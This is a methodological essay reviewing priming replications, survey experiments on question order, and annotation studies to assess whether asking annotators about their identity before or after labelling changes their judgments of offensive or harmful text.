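Most annotation tasks have no correct answer, so experiments on attitudes and choices are a closer comparison than maths tests. Carter, Ferguson and Hassin (2011) reported in *A Single Exposure to the American Flag Shifts Support Toward Republicanism up to 8 Months Later* that seeing an American flag moved people's political views to the right. In one experiment, participants guessed what time of day several photographs were taken. Those whose photographs included flags then gave answers to political questions that were about half a standard deviation more conservative.

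Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2014 as part of the Many Labs project, with several thousand people in dozens of samples. The average effect was about 0.03. Seeing a national flag didn't noticeably change political attitudes, which is reassuring for the many annotation projects that ask people to judge political content. But participants only saw the flag in passing, and nobody asked them whether they were American or how much being American mattered to them.

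Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) used a cue much closer to a demographic form in their well-known study of bankers, *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*. They asked some employees of a large international bank about their work, such as which bank employed them and what they did there, and asked others about everyday life, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, and each winning toss could earn them $20.

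An honest group should report about 50% winning tosses. The bankers who had answered everyday questions reported 51.6%, and those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2%. Cohn and colleagues concluded that thinking about their profession made the bankers more dishonest, perhaps because they associated it with a norm of pursuing money. People in other industries didn't become more dishonest when asked about their work.

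The original experiment tested only 128 bankers, all from one company. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, repeated it with 768 bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. This is good evidence that asking bankers about their profession doesn't generally make them cheat. The original result may still be real, because norms can differ between banks, and banks that agree to such a study may be unusually confident in their staff.

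If the effect of an identity question depends on the norms of a particular workplace, a dataset builder can't assume that a result from one annotator pool will hold in another.

Economists have reported similar effects for ethnicity and religion. In *Social Identity and Preferences* (2010), Benjamin, Choi and Strickland found that Asian-American participants were more willing to wait for a larger payment after a questionnaire reminded them of their ethnicity. Black participants from non-immigrant families also became more patient when reminded of their race, but Black immigrants did not. Reminders of gender had no effect on anyone's patience or willingness to take risks. In *Religious Identity and Economic Behavior* (2016), Benjamin, Choi and Fisher reported that religious cues made Protestants contribute more to a common fund and Catholics contribute less.

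The religious result would matter most for annotation if it were reliable, because a form that pushed groups apart in this way would inflate the R² for religion. But both papers compared several groups on several kinds of choice, and that many comparisons are likely to produce some differences by chance. An independent team would need to repeat the comparisons that came out significant.

Related work on religious priming gives little reason for confidence in identity priming. In an experiment by Shariff and Norenzayan (2007), people gave more money to a stranger after unscrambling sentences with words such as "divine" and "sacred". Gomes and McCullough (2015) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and a registered plan, and found no effect. A meta-analysis by Shariff and colleagues still concluded that religious cues make people more generous. When van Elk and colleagues reanalysed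 its data in 2015, one method of correcting for publication bias suggested that the effect came entirely from that bias, while another suggested that it was real. Because the methods disagreed, they argued for relying on registered replications instead of meta-analyses.

### From test scores to moral judgments

The failed replications of stereotype threat are limited evidence about how identity cues affect annotation. According to the theory, scores fall because worry uses up attention that a hard test requires. Choosing between a 3 and a 4 for a comment doesn't require that kind of attention, and annotators can change their answer without any loss of ability. Identity cues might therefore affect how offended annotators say they are even if they don't affect test scores.

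Stereotype threat theory gives little reason to expect an effect in annotation, because labelling comments is rarely at the limit of anyone's ability and a single label has few consequences for the person who gives it. Group norms are a more likely source of influence. A Catholic annotator who has just stated his religion might feel that he ought to object to a joke about the Pope. The flag and banker experiments are better tests of this idea, and neither effect appeared in a larger sample, which makes a large effect on labels less likely.

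It would take only a small effect to matter, though, because identity explains so little of the variation in labels. Suppose women and men differ by 0.35 standard deviations, and answering a question about gender raises women's ratings by another 0.1 and leaves men's unchanged. The share of variance that gender explains then rises from

0.35² / (0.35² + 4) = 3.0%

to

0.45² / (0.45² + 4) = 4.8%

A shift too small to interest most psychologists would increase the apparent influence of gender by more than half. Even with 822 women, the replication by Stoevenbelt and colleagues could not rule out an effect of 0.1. The average of the independent priming replications is precise enough, but it comes mostly from incidental cues and combines many different outcomes.

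With one rating per person, researchers would need about 1,570 women who answer the gender question first and as many who answer it last to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1. Annotation studies need fewer people because each person gives many labels. About 400 women in each group would be enough if every woman rated the same 50 comments and consistent differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings of the same item, as in POPQUORN.

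Asking annotators about their identity may also have little effect on the comments for which identity matters most. A Muslim annotator who reads an insult aimed at Muslims doesn't need a form to remind her that she is Muslim. The question could have more influence on how she rates an ambiguous remark that she would otherwise not have connected with her religion. An experiment that reported only the average rating over all comments could miss this difference, so researchers should decide beforehand which comments they expect to be sensitive to the question. Opinion surveys that vary when they ask about identity are closer to annotation tasks than maths tests are, because they also record judgments for which there is no answer key.

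## Survey experiments on when to ask about identity

Political scientists who study group differences have to decide when to ask about identity, just as annotation projects do. In a survey experiment, they randomly give people different versions of a text or question and compare the answers. They often want to know whether the effect depends on a *moderator*, a trait of the respondent such as gender or racial attitudes. If they ask about the trait before the experiment, the question may change how people respond to the experiment, which is *priming bias*. If they ask afterwards, the experiment may change how people describe themselves, which causes *post-treatment bias*.

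Post-treatment bias is the less obvious problem. D'Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz (2025), in *Where to place sensitive questions?*, explain it with an example from a 2018 paper by Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres. Suppose researchers randomly assign some people to a civics programme and measure everyone's interest in politics afterwards. If the programme makes some uninterested people interested, the interested people who took it will include them, while the interested people in the control group were interested all along. The two interested groups are therefore not comparable, even though the assignment was random.

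Question order was central to at least one dispute in political science. Mendelberg argued in 2001 that implicit racial appeals in American campaigns work better than explicit ones. Huber and Lapinski found no such difference in 2006, but they had asked people about their racial attitudes first. Mendelberg replied that these questions had made people think about race, so they noticed appeals they would otherwise have missed. Researchers didn't settle on one practice afterwards. Among the 19 experiments on racial prejudice that d'Urso and colleagues found in leading journals from 2010 to early 2018, researchers asked about prejudice after the experiment in seven, just before it in five, and in an earlier survey in seven.

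### The case for asking last

Klar, Leeper and Robison (2019), in *Studying Identities with Experiments*, argue that researchers who study identity are often right to ask about it afterwards, particularly if their participants are women or members of minorities. In their view, if researchers ask first, the experiment measures how people respond when their identity is on their minds rather than how they respond in general.

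In a correction published in 2020, Klar and colleagues set out how the choice depends on the trait:

| Trait | Asking before | Asking after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed or stable | Risk of priming | Fine |
| The experiment can change it, but asking can't prime people | Fine | Risk of post-treatment bias |
| The experiment can't change it, but asking can prime people | Risk of priming | Fine |
| The experiment can change it, and asking can prime people | Risk of priming | Risk of post-treatment bias |

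In this table, asking last is always safe for a stable trait such as age. But the table doesn't give the size of either risk, and its first row assumes that asking about a stable trait can always prime people. If asking about age has no effect on anyone, the order doesn't matter.

Some experiments have found that reminders of identity change political opinions. Transue (2007), in *Identity Salience, Identity Acceptance, and Racial Policy Attitudes*, reported that making a shared national identity salient increased support for a tax increase. Klar reported in 2013 that reminders of competing identities could influence political preferences. Both researchers were trying to produce this effect, so we can't infer from their results how often a routine form would produce it. Transue argues that a shared identity brings racial groups closer together, so reminding annotators of one might narrow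 the gaps between them, while a question about ethnicity might widen them.

### Experiments that vary the order

Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, chose a case where they expected both problems to be severe. Americans are more likely to say the government spends too much on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor". Albertson and Jessee repeated this comparison with 1,590 online workers and randomly put four questions about racial resentment before or after it. Such questions ask, for example, whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder.

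On a scale from −1 (too little spending) to 1 (too much), the word "welfare" raised answers by 0.27. This effect was 0.04 smaller when the racial questions came afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). But the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.07, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.19 to 0.11. Asking afterwards could have reduced the effect of the word by as much as two thirds or increased it by as much as two fifths. Albertson and Jessee say they can't rule out small or even some modest differences.

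They also found little evidence that the experiment changed people's racial resentment. Those who had just read about "welfare" scored about 7% lower than those who had answered the racial questions first, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.12).

*Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test by Sheagley and Clifford. They compared several experiments in which people answered the questions about moderators either just before the experiment or in an earlier survey, and found similar estimated effects. According to d'Urso and colleagues, the one exception was racial resentment, the same attitude for which Albertson and Jessee found no clear effect of order. Sheagley and Clifford warn against generalising to every kind of study. Their comparison also relies on any priming from the earlier survey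 having worn off, but Blackwell and colleagues cite evidence that some priming effects last for weeks.

D'Urso and colleagues focused on questions about prejudice, which they thought especially likely to affect later answers. They ran two new studies and reanalysed data from two older ones.

| Respondents | Main task | Sensitive questions | When people answered them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 885 white Americans | Saying how far they supported Black Lives Matter after reading one of two descriptions | Racial resentment | Before or after |
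| 590 white Americans | Choosing which of two immigrants should get a green card | Resentment of Muslim Americans | A week earlier, just before or after |
| US adults, in two experiments | Judging health and welfare policies after reading racial messages | Symbolic racism | In an earlier survey, just before or after |
| 390 Florida residents | Choosing between two candidates for judge | Symbolic sexism | Before or after |

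The order made no significant difference to people's average prejudice scores or their average answers on the main task in any of the studies. For the Black Lives Matter study, the appendix to *Where to place sensitive questions?* shows that support for the movement was 3.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 0.11 standard deviations, when the racial questions came first. The standard error was 2.0, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 points higher to 7.2 points lower. A shift of 0.11 standard deviations in only one group's ratings would make identity look much more predictive than it is, so an effect that matters for annotation could go undetected in a study of 885 people.

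The results were less stable when d'Urso and colleagues divided people by their level of prejudice. One description of Black Lives Matter emphasised violence against Black women, and the other emphasised Black people as a distinct nation. The table shows how much more support, in points, the first description received.

| Respondents | Racial questions first | Racial questions last |
| --- | --- | --- |
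| Low racial resentment | 2 | 7 |
| High racial resentment | 8 | Less than 1 |

Only the 7 and the 8 are significant. A researcher who asked first would conclude that the description matters to people with high resentment, while one who asked last would conclude that it matters to those with low resentment. But a direct test of the reversal, calculated from the reported p-values, gives a p-value of about 0.07. When d'Urso and colleagues used the full resentment scale instead of splitting it in half, the corresponding estimate was close to zero, although its standard error was large. They hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so the reversal may well be due to chance.

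The green card study had a similar result. Among people with high resentment of Muslims, the chance of choosing a Muslim immigrant was about 11 percentage points higher when the resentment questions came last than when they came just before the task. D'Urso and colleagues suggest that asking first may have influenced people's choices. But people who had answered a week earlier were also about 9 points less likely to choose a Muslim than those who answered last. If fresh priming were responsible, these two groups should have been more alike. The task may have changed who scored high on resentment, which would be post-treatment bias. For Christian immigrants, the group that had answered a week earlier differed from the other two, though with so many comparisons some such differences will appear by chance.

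How bluntly researchers ask may matter more than when they ask. In *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, Christiani, Kelly and Morgan compared people who first answered one of three sets of racial questions with people who answered none. They found no widespread bias, but questions about whether people endorse racial stereotypes biased the results. They had expected that blunt questions might shrink an experiment's effect by making everyone, including the control group, think about race. Mendelberg raised a similar objection to Huber and Lapinski's experiment.

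These results are somewhat reassuring for annotation projects. If four questions about racial resentment barely change the answers that follow, a question about gender or age probably won't change them much either. But most of this evidence concerns people's attitudes towards other groups, and both new studies by d'Urso and colleagues included only white Americans. Klar and colleagues were mainly concerned about women and minorities being reminded of their own identity, and there is much less evidence on that.

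### What each order can show

Blackwell and colleagues asked what researchers can learn from each order without assuming that the biases are small. Their method carries over to annotation if we treat the content of a comment as the treatment and the annotator's identity as the moderator. Suppose a project has two versions of a comment, one with a slur against women and one without, and randomly gives each annotator one version to label as offensive or not. It wants to know whether the slur has a larger effect on women's labels than on men's:

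effect of the slur = share calling the version with the slur offensive − share calling the version without it offensive

difference in effects = effect on women − effect on men

Ideally, the project would use labels from people who haven't yet been asked about their identity, and identity reports from people who haven't yet done the task, which can influence what they report. No annotator can provide both, because each one answers the identity question either before or after the task.

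Suppose the project asks about gender first and gets these results:

| Annotators | Offensive with the slur | Offensive without it | Effect of the slur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Men | 55% | 30% | 25 points |

The difference in effects is 15 points, or 0.15. But the gender question may have changed any of these labels. Without it, perhaps no woman would have called the version with the slur offensive and every woman would have called the other version offensive, which would make the effect on women −1. If the reverse were true of men, the effect on them would be 1, and the difference would be −2. If both effects were reversed, the difference would be 2. The difference must lie between −2 and 2 even without any data, so labels collected after the gender question can't narrow the range for the unprimed difference unless we assume something about priming.

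Nobody believes in priming this extreme, and a modest assumption already narrows the range. Suppose that asking about gender can only make people more likely to call a comment offensive. Each true percentage then lies between zero and the observed one. The effect on women is between −0.30 and 0.70, and the effect on men is between −0.30 and 0.55, so the difference in effects lies between

−0.30 − 0.55 = −0.85

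and

0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00

This range still includes zero, and Blackwell and colleagues prove that it always will under this assumption. It is more useful to limit how many people the question can affect. If it changes at most a share θ of the labels in each cell of the table, and only in one direction, each percentage can be too high by at most θ. Two of the four percentages count positively towards the difference and two negatively, so the errors can move it by at most 2θ either way:

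true difference = 0.15 ± 2θ

The slur clearly has a larger effect on women as long as θ is below 7.5%. If the question could raise some labels and lower others, all four errors could add up, and the limit would fall to 3.75%.

Asking last gives unprimed labels, but now the reported identity may be wrong. Randomly assigning the versions of the comment isn't enough here either, because the range for the difference can never be narrower than −1 to 1 without further assumptions. Blackwell and colleagues therefore consider two. The task can change people's answers to the identity question in only one direction, and the control version, here the one without the slur, doesn't change them at all. The range then has a width of at most

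change in the share giving an answer / (share × (1 − share))

where "share" is the share giving that answer after the control version. For gender the change should be almost zero, so the range shrinks to almost a single value.

Attitudes are a different matter. Suppose the project asks whether online abuse is a serious problem, and 40% of annotators say yes after the version without the slur, compared with 46% after the version with it. The width can then be as much as

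0.06 / (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.25

or 25 percentage points. A difference of 15 points between the annotators who are worried about abuse and those who aren't could disappear within that range.

Blackwell and colleagues applied their method to Horowitz and Klaus's survey experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley, in which people heard a campaign speech that either mentioned land rights or didn't. Horowitz and Klaus had expected the land speech to work better on people who felt insecure about their land, and they randomized whether people were asked about this before or after the speech. A conventional analysis of 375 people from one ethnic group suggested that the land speech raised support for the candidate by 25 to 50 percentage points more among those who felt insecure than among those who felt secure.

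This estimate depended heavily on people's answers about their land being stable. Among those who answered after the speech, the lower limit for the difference fell to zero if the timing of the question had changed just 7% of the answers. At 12%, which Blackwell and colleagues consider reasonable, the range ran from −1.02 to 1.14. Among people who answered first, priming would have had to affect about 20% of the answers about the candidate to bring the lower limit to zero, assuming it worked in only one direction. (Even without any priming, the sample was too small for that estimate to be significant.)

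These are worst cases, in which the people who change their answers are those who distort the comparison most. Some of the errors would probably cancel out. But a small average effect of question order doesn't prove that few people changed their answers. If asking about identity first makes 6% of people harsher and another 6% milder, the average stays the same although 12% of the labels have changed.

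Randomising the order, as Horowitz and Klaus did, lets researchers estimate the average effect of order on both the labels and the moderator. It can't show which individuals would have answered differently, so Blackwell and colleagues still need assumptions to narrow the range. But for a stable attribute such as gender, a project can compare the gap between women's and men's labels when the question comes first with the gap when it comes last. Since the task doesn't change who reports being a woman, any real difference between the two gaps is an effect of asking first.

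Varying one feature while holding the rest constant is harder in annotation than in a survey. Reddit comments with slurs also differ from those without them in length, topic and much else, so a project that uses existing comments can't attribute a difference in annotators' judgments to the slur alone. It can at least assign comments to annotators at random, which makes it less likely that one group receives different material from another.

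### Choosing when to ask

For gender, age, ethnicity and education, the best default is to ask at the end. An hour-long task is very unlikely to change any of them, and questions asked last can't prime the annotator's judgments. There may be a few exceptions. For example, a man with one Asian parent might be more inclined to tick "Asian" after reading fifty anti-Asian comments, or less inclined to answer at all. Asking at the end is riskier for questions about how much an identity matters to a person, because the task could easily influence the answer.

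Asking last also means that annotators who give up halfway never describe themselves. If the comments make members of the groups they insult quit more often, the project won't know whom it has lost. Blackwell and colleagues point out that many survey companies hold basic demographic information about their panel members from earlier surveys. A project could use these records to fill quotas and to see who dropped out, without asking anything before the task. Since some workers lie to qualify for paid studies, it would be sensible to ask again at the end, when the answer no longer affects their pay.

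Questions about political ideology and views on online abuse are better suited to a separate session some weeks before the annotation task. The task can't influence answers that people have already given, and most priming from the questions should have faded by the time they annotate. The main drawback is that people drop out between sessions. In the green card study, 303 people completed the first session and 213 returned a week later, a loss of 30%. At that rate, a project that needs 400 annotators would have to start with about 570. If the people who leave differ from those who stay, the final sample will also be less representative.

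D'Urso and colleagues instead recommend asking about prejudice before the experiment unless researchers have a specific reason not to, because they found little sign of priming and asking afterwards could undo the benefits of random assignment. This is compatible with the advice to ask about gender or age last, since the task can influence attitudes much more easily than answers about demographics. A project limited to one session could follow both recommendations by putting a few neutrally worded attitude questions at the start and the demographic questions at the end. The attitude questions might still prime people, but the results so far suggest the effect would usually be small.

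Randomising whether identity questions come before or after the rating task is worthwhile mainly for projects large enough to detect an effect of the order. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that asking first widens the gap between women's and men's ratings by 0.1 standard deviations. If everyone rates the same 50 comments and annotators differ as much as those in POPQUORN, the researchers need about 830 women and 830 men for each order, or about 3,300 annotators in total. With 250 annotators, randomising would expose half the labels to possible priming and reveal very little about whether it had occurred, so a project of that size should ask everyone about identity last.

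## Experiments that bring identity to mind during annotation

Some researchers ask annotators about identity last to avoid influencing the labels. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decide whether tweets sent to public figures were misogynistic hate speech. Each worker labelled 30 tweets, then answered questionnaires about personality, morality and sexism, and gave their gender, politics and income last. Hettiachchi and colleagues chose this order because earlier work suggested that describing yourself at the start makes you more self-aware and can change your later answers.

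Other projects ask about identity before annotation begins. For *P1SCO* (2026), 543 people in the UK answered questions about their background and personality before they sorted sentences into ten "social dimensions". The researchers checked the answers against profiles that Prolific, the recruitment platform, already held, so they could probably have asked the questions at the end. *NLPositionality* (2023) had a better reason to ask first. It used people's answers to choose which texts to show them, so that each group judged some texts that nobody from the group had judged before. None of these projects compared asking before annotation with asking after it.

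### How much the set-up changes labels

The order is a reasonable concern, because much more mundane features of a task can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to five screen designs, which differed only in how they arranged the two labelling questions. Everyone labelled up to 50 tweets from the same set of 3,000, using the same definitions, and answered demographic questions at the end.

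| Arrangement of the questions | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

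The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. Effort may explain part of the gap. Kern and colleagues point out that survey respondents often settle for a good-enough answer, and annotators could move on from the single screen after one tick.

Some of the smaller differences are less certain than the paper suggests. It reports a t statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point gap between asking about hate speech first and asking about it second, on separate screens. Even if every label had come from a different person, that gap would be only two or three standard errors from zero. If these annotators differed from each other as much as those in POPQUORN, the standard error would be about two points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The 6.7-point gap would still be significant.

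The answer options can matter even more. Hettiachchi and colleagues had workers label one set of tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", then a second set as one of five kinds of hate speech or "not hate speech". Among tweets that the research team did not consider hateful, the share that workers labelled as hate speech rose from 28% to 50%. Careless answers could account for part of this increase, because someone clicking at random would pick hate speech half the time in the first task and five times out of six in the second.

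The apparent influence of gender also changed. In the first task, women labelled 42% of the tweets as hate speech and men labelled 31%, a significant difference, but the difference was not significant in the second task. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have contributed.

Labels also drift within a task. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that people became slightly less likely to call statements hateful or offensive as they worked through them. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. Practice can change labels too. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), experts identified an average of 2.28 consequences of an attempt at social influence before an annotation task and 3.27 after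 it, while the average for non-experts barely changed.

Effort also matters outside hate speech. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, found that participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when correcting took more work. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave the tweets from Kern and colleagues to seven language models in 12 designs and found that the models' labels also changed with the design. Language models have no childhood or ethnicity to be reminded of, so labels can change with the form for reasons unrelated to identity.

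An earlier experiment, mentioned in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), came closer to the question by priming some annotators to think about dialect and race. However, the priming concerned the person who wrote the text. Learning about a writer can change what a sentence means, while filling in a demographic form only reminds annotators of what they already know about themselves.

### Asking annotators to reflect on themselves

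Arzberger and colleagues deliberately bring identity to mind with a method they call *reflexive annotating*, in which annotators examine how their own social position shapes a judgment as they make it. They tried it with 30 workers on Prolific and interviewed five of them afterwards.

In the first of three stages, the workers described their ethnicity, gender and ability. They then noted how each of these had helped or hurt them in areas such as education, work and relationships. In the last stage, they rated the fairness of two texts, the job advertisement for an assistant to a "male-dominated executive team" and an advertisement for skincare products. They then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to one or more aspects of their identity, and explained the connection. The task took 32 minutes on average and produced two ratings per person.

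Workers drew on different identities for different texts. One Black woman cited her gender when she objected to the job advertisement, but her ethnicity when she objected to the skincare advertisement, which she thought treated darker skin as inferior. Arzberger and colleagues think this supports their objection to fixed checklists.

This is plausible, but the subject of a text could produce the same pattern. The job advertisement mentions women and a male-dominated team, so almost anyone who had to name a relevant identity would probably say gender. Two workers responded to a phrase about "flawless fairness" in the skincare advertisement, which could easily bring skin colour to mind. (The phrase doesn't appear in the version printed in the paper's appendix, so the workers may have seen a different text.)

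The best evidence of a changed judgment comes from the woman who called the job advertisement very fair and then objected to its native-English requirement. But she gave that rating after completing the first two stages, so thinking about her ethnicity, gender and ability had not prompted the objection. She objected when she reread the text to look for unfair passages, and any careful second reading might have had the same effect. The screen also listed identities she could attach, including "native language(s)", which may have given her the idea.

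Some workers found the reflection unpleasant. A man of mixed white and Black Caribbean background found it emotional to remember his childhood, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman hesitated to share personal details until she was reassured that Prolific wouldn't pass them on. Others did as little as possible, including one man whose entire explanation was the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as deliberate withdrawal rather than misunderstanding. They may be right, but a worker in a hurry could write the same thing.

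Every worker in this study went through the reflection, so there is no comparison group that rated the same texts without it. We therefore can't tell whether the reflection changed the average rating, widened differences between groups or had no effect. Arzberger and colleagues were mainly interested in the written explanations, and the study works for that purpose. It shows that many crowd workers can explain how their background bears on a judgment, and that some prefer not to.

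### A comparison with and without elicitation

Munir and colleagues did include a comparison group. They recruited 104 people in the US and Canada, and each rated ten short posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), giving 1,040 labels. The posts were about immigration, religion or gender, and the researchers had written them to be ambiguous. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Most readers could take this as nostalgia, while an immigrant might take it as a complaint about people like her.

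Before rating any posts, 60 of the participants went through a procedure that Munir and colleagues call *elicitation*. They stated their connection to the topic and read a vignette, a short description of a public dispute. A language model then asked them about their own lives for up to five turns, meant to cover seven areas of experience such as class, language, race and disability. The model turned the conversation into a first-person narrative of at least 120 words, which participants could reopen while rating the posts. The other 44 skipped this procedure and stated their connection to the topic after rating the posts.

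| Measure | With elicitation | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average harm rating (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts rated clearly harmful | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Felt relevance of own identity (1–5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Spread of labels per post (entropy, in bits) | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Median length of session | 51 minutes | 44 minutes |

*Entropy* measures how widely the labels for a post are spread. It is 0 if everyone gives the same label and 2.32 bits if all five labels are equally common. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

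The 0.34-point difference in harm ratings, roughly 0.45 standard deviations, is statistically significant when each person counts once (p = 0.029). The 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.64 points, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Munir and colleagues chose posts for which background should matter most, and they regard their estimates as an upper limit for ordinary material.

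Half of the participants had direct experience of the topic, according to their Prolific profiles. For immigration, this meant having moved to the country where they now lived. Harm ratings did not differ detectably between participants with and without direct experience (p = 0.61). Those with experience gave ratings about 0.13 points higher, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.42, so a moderate difference remains possible.

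The gap between people with direct experience and everyone else shrank from 0.20 points without elicitation to 0.08 with it. We might expect the gap to widen if elicitation had brought out what people with direct experience know. With 22 to 30 people in each combination, the change is too small to interpret, but it doesn't support the idea that reminders of identity push these groups apart.

### Who ended up in which group

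This comparison shows the effect of elicitation only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment would make large differences between them unlikely, but Munir and colleagues never say that they assigned people randomly. The difference in group size, 60 against 44, comes entirely from the immigration posts, where 36 people had the elicitation and 20 did not. They ran that part first and used it to develop their procedure.

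Only people in the elicitation group learned at the start that the study was about lived experience, and their session was longer and more personal. If people with little interest in the subject were more likely to drop out of this group, those who stayed might have given harsher ratings even without the elicitation. The paper doesn't report how many people dropped out of each group.

The study may also have underestimated the effect, because the comparison group was prompted to think about identity too. For every post, they had to say how relevant their identity felt and write at least 50 words on their reasoning, including whether their identity or experience had affected it. Only the first rating from each person in that group came before any such prompt, and 44 ratings are too few to conclude much from.

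### Real knowledge or a hint about what researchers want

The higher harm ratings have two main possible explanations. Elicitation may have reminded people of experiences that help them recognise a hostile meaning. It may also have revealed to them what the researchers hoped to find, which psychologists call a *demand characteristic*. Munir and colleagues acknowledge both explanations but argue against the second, mainly because of the entropy result. They reason that people's labels should have become more alike if they had simply picked up a hint.

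That doesn't follow if some people take the hint and others ignore it. Suppose ten annotators all rate a post 2. A hint about hidden harm moves five of them to a 3 and leaves the other five where they were. The average rises from 2 to 2.5, and the entropy rises from 0 to

−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

Disagreement has increased, although nobody has remembered anything relevant. (A small part of the measured increase is also a statistical artefact. Entropy tends to come out too low in small samples, and fewer people rated the immigration posts without elicitation. This accounts for about 0.02 of the difference of 0.17 bits.)

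Agreement also changed less uniformly than the overall result suggests. Alpha fell for religion, from 0.103 to 0.001, and for gender, from 0.130 to 0.031, but rose slightly for immigration, which had the most participants. With an alpha near zero, two people judging the same post agree no more than two people judging different posts. After elicitation, participants therefore had almost no shared view of which religion posts were worse, even though they rated the purely religious ones 0.8 points higher on average. This looks more like a general increase in suspicion than recognition of particular coded phrases. Munir and colleagues could reply that participants with different experiences recognize hidden meanings in different posts.

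The gender posts are better evidence for their view. Elicitation left the average harm rating almost unchanged, at 2.88 compared with 2.94, but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. If elicitation had only hinted that participants should look for harm, the average should have risen. Some participants also used their own background to explain why they found a post harmless. But only 12 people in each group rated these posts.

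The vignettes may explain the contrast between religion and gender. The religion vignette described a bakery that faced hostile reviews and a boycott after celebrating a minority holiday. The gender vignette described a campus argument in which students on both sides complained of discrimination. Reading about the bakery could make anyone more alert to religious hostility, whatever their own history, while readers of the campus argument could find support for either side.

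Munir and colleagues also analysed 240 written explanations from 24 of the participants. With elicitation, 51% of the explanations appealed to personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 21% without it. The share that appealed only to the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. Among people recruited without direct experience of the topic, the share who mentioned any of the seven areas of experience rose from 10% to 48%, and the area they mentioned was often one that the recruitment filter hadn't covered. Some people in the gender scenario, for instance, wrote about class or the region where they grew up.

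These explanations show that elicitation changed how participants justified their ratings, but they are weaker evidence of why participants gave those ratings. Participants had just discussed their lives and could reopen a summary of the conversation as they wrote, so it isn't surprising that they mentioned what they had discussed. Two of the 12 sampled participants with elicitation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Five of the 12 summaries that Munir and colleagues checked contained something the conversation didn't support, so some participants may have been responding partly to a language model's account of their lives.

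Hettiachchi and colleagues' interviews with nine other crowd workers make the demand explanation more believable. One worker said that the people who commission tasks "are not looking for my opinion". Another avoided subjective judgments because some requesters refuse to pay for them. Workers whose pay depends on approval have good reason to look for clues about the expected answer, and a long conversation about their background is a strong clue.

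The same interviews suggest a third possibility, that workers who usually suppress their own views might take the conversation as permission to express them. Their ratings would then change because of what the researchers seemed to want, but would also reflect their views more honestly. Researchers who want personal judgments could get the same benefit by saying so in the instructions, without asking workers about their childhood.

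A better experiment could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same introduction and having the comparison group discuss an unrelated topic, such as cooking, for the same length of time. It would also include some plainly harmless posts. If elicitation raised the harm ratings of those too, a hint would be the more likely cause. For the ambiguous posts, members of the targeted group could write down the hidden meaning beforehand, and the researchers could check whether elicitation helps other members identify it.

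Even a convincing effect would be weak evidence about whether filling in an ordinary identity form changes ratings. Participants in the elicitation group typically spent about 19 minutes on everything other than rating posts, compared with 8 minutes in the other group. The elicitation group received a vignette, a conversation and a written narrative together, so the study can't separate their effects. Ticking boxes for gender and ethnicity takes less than a minute and requires no recall.

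### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned annotators to fill in a form about their identity before or after a labelling task. The study by Munir and colleagues is the closest. Laboratory replications of priming and survey experiments on question order suggest that any effect is small, so a trial would have to be large to detect it.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, with one rating per person, each group needs

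n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.10, this gives about 1,570 people per group. We can turn the calculation around to see what Munir and colleagues could have detected with 60 and 44 people:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/60 + 1/44) = 0.56

Their estimate of about 0.45 is smaller than that. If it were exactly right, a second study of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of finding a significant effect.

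Testing whether the form affects women and men differently requires a much larger trial. If each group is half women and half men, the estimated effect on women is based on half as many people as the overall estimate, which doubles its variance. Subtracting the equally uncertain estimate for men doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between the two effects therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.10, or about 6,300 in each group.

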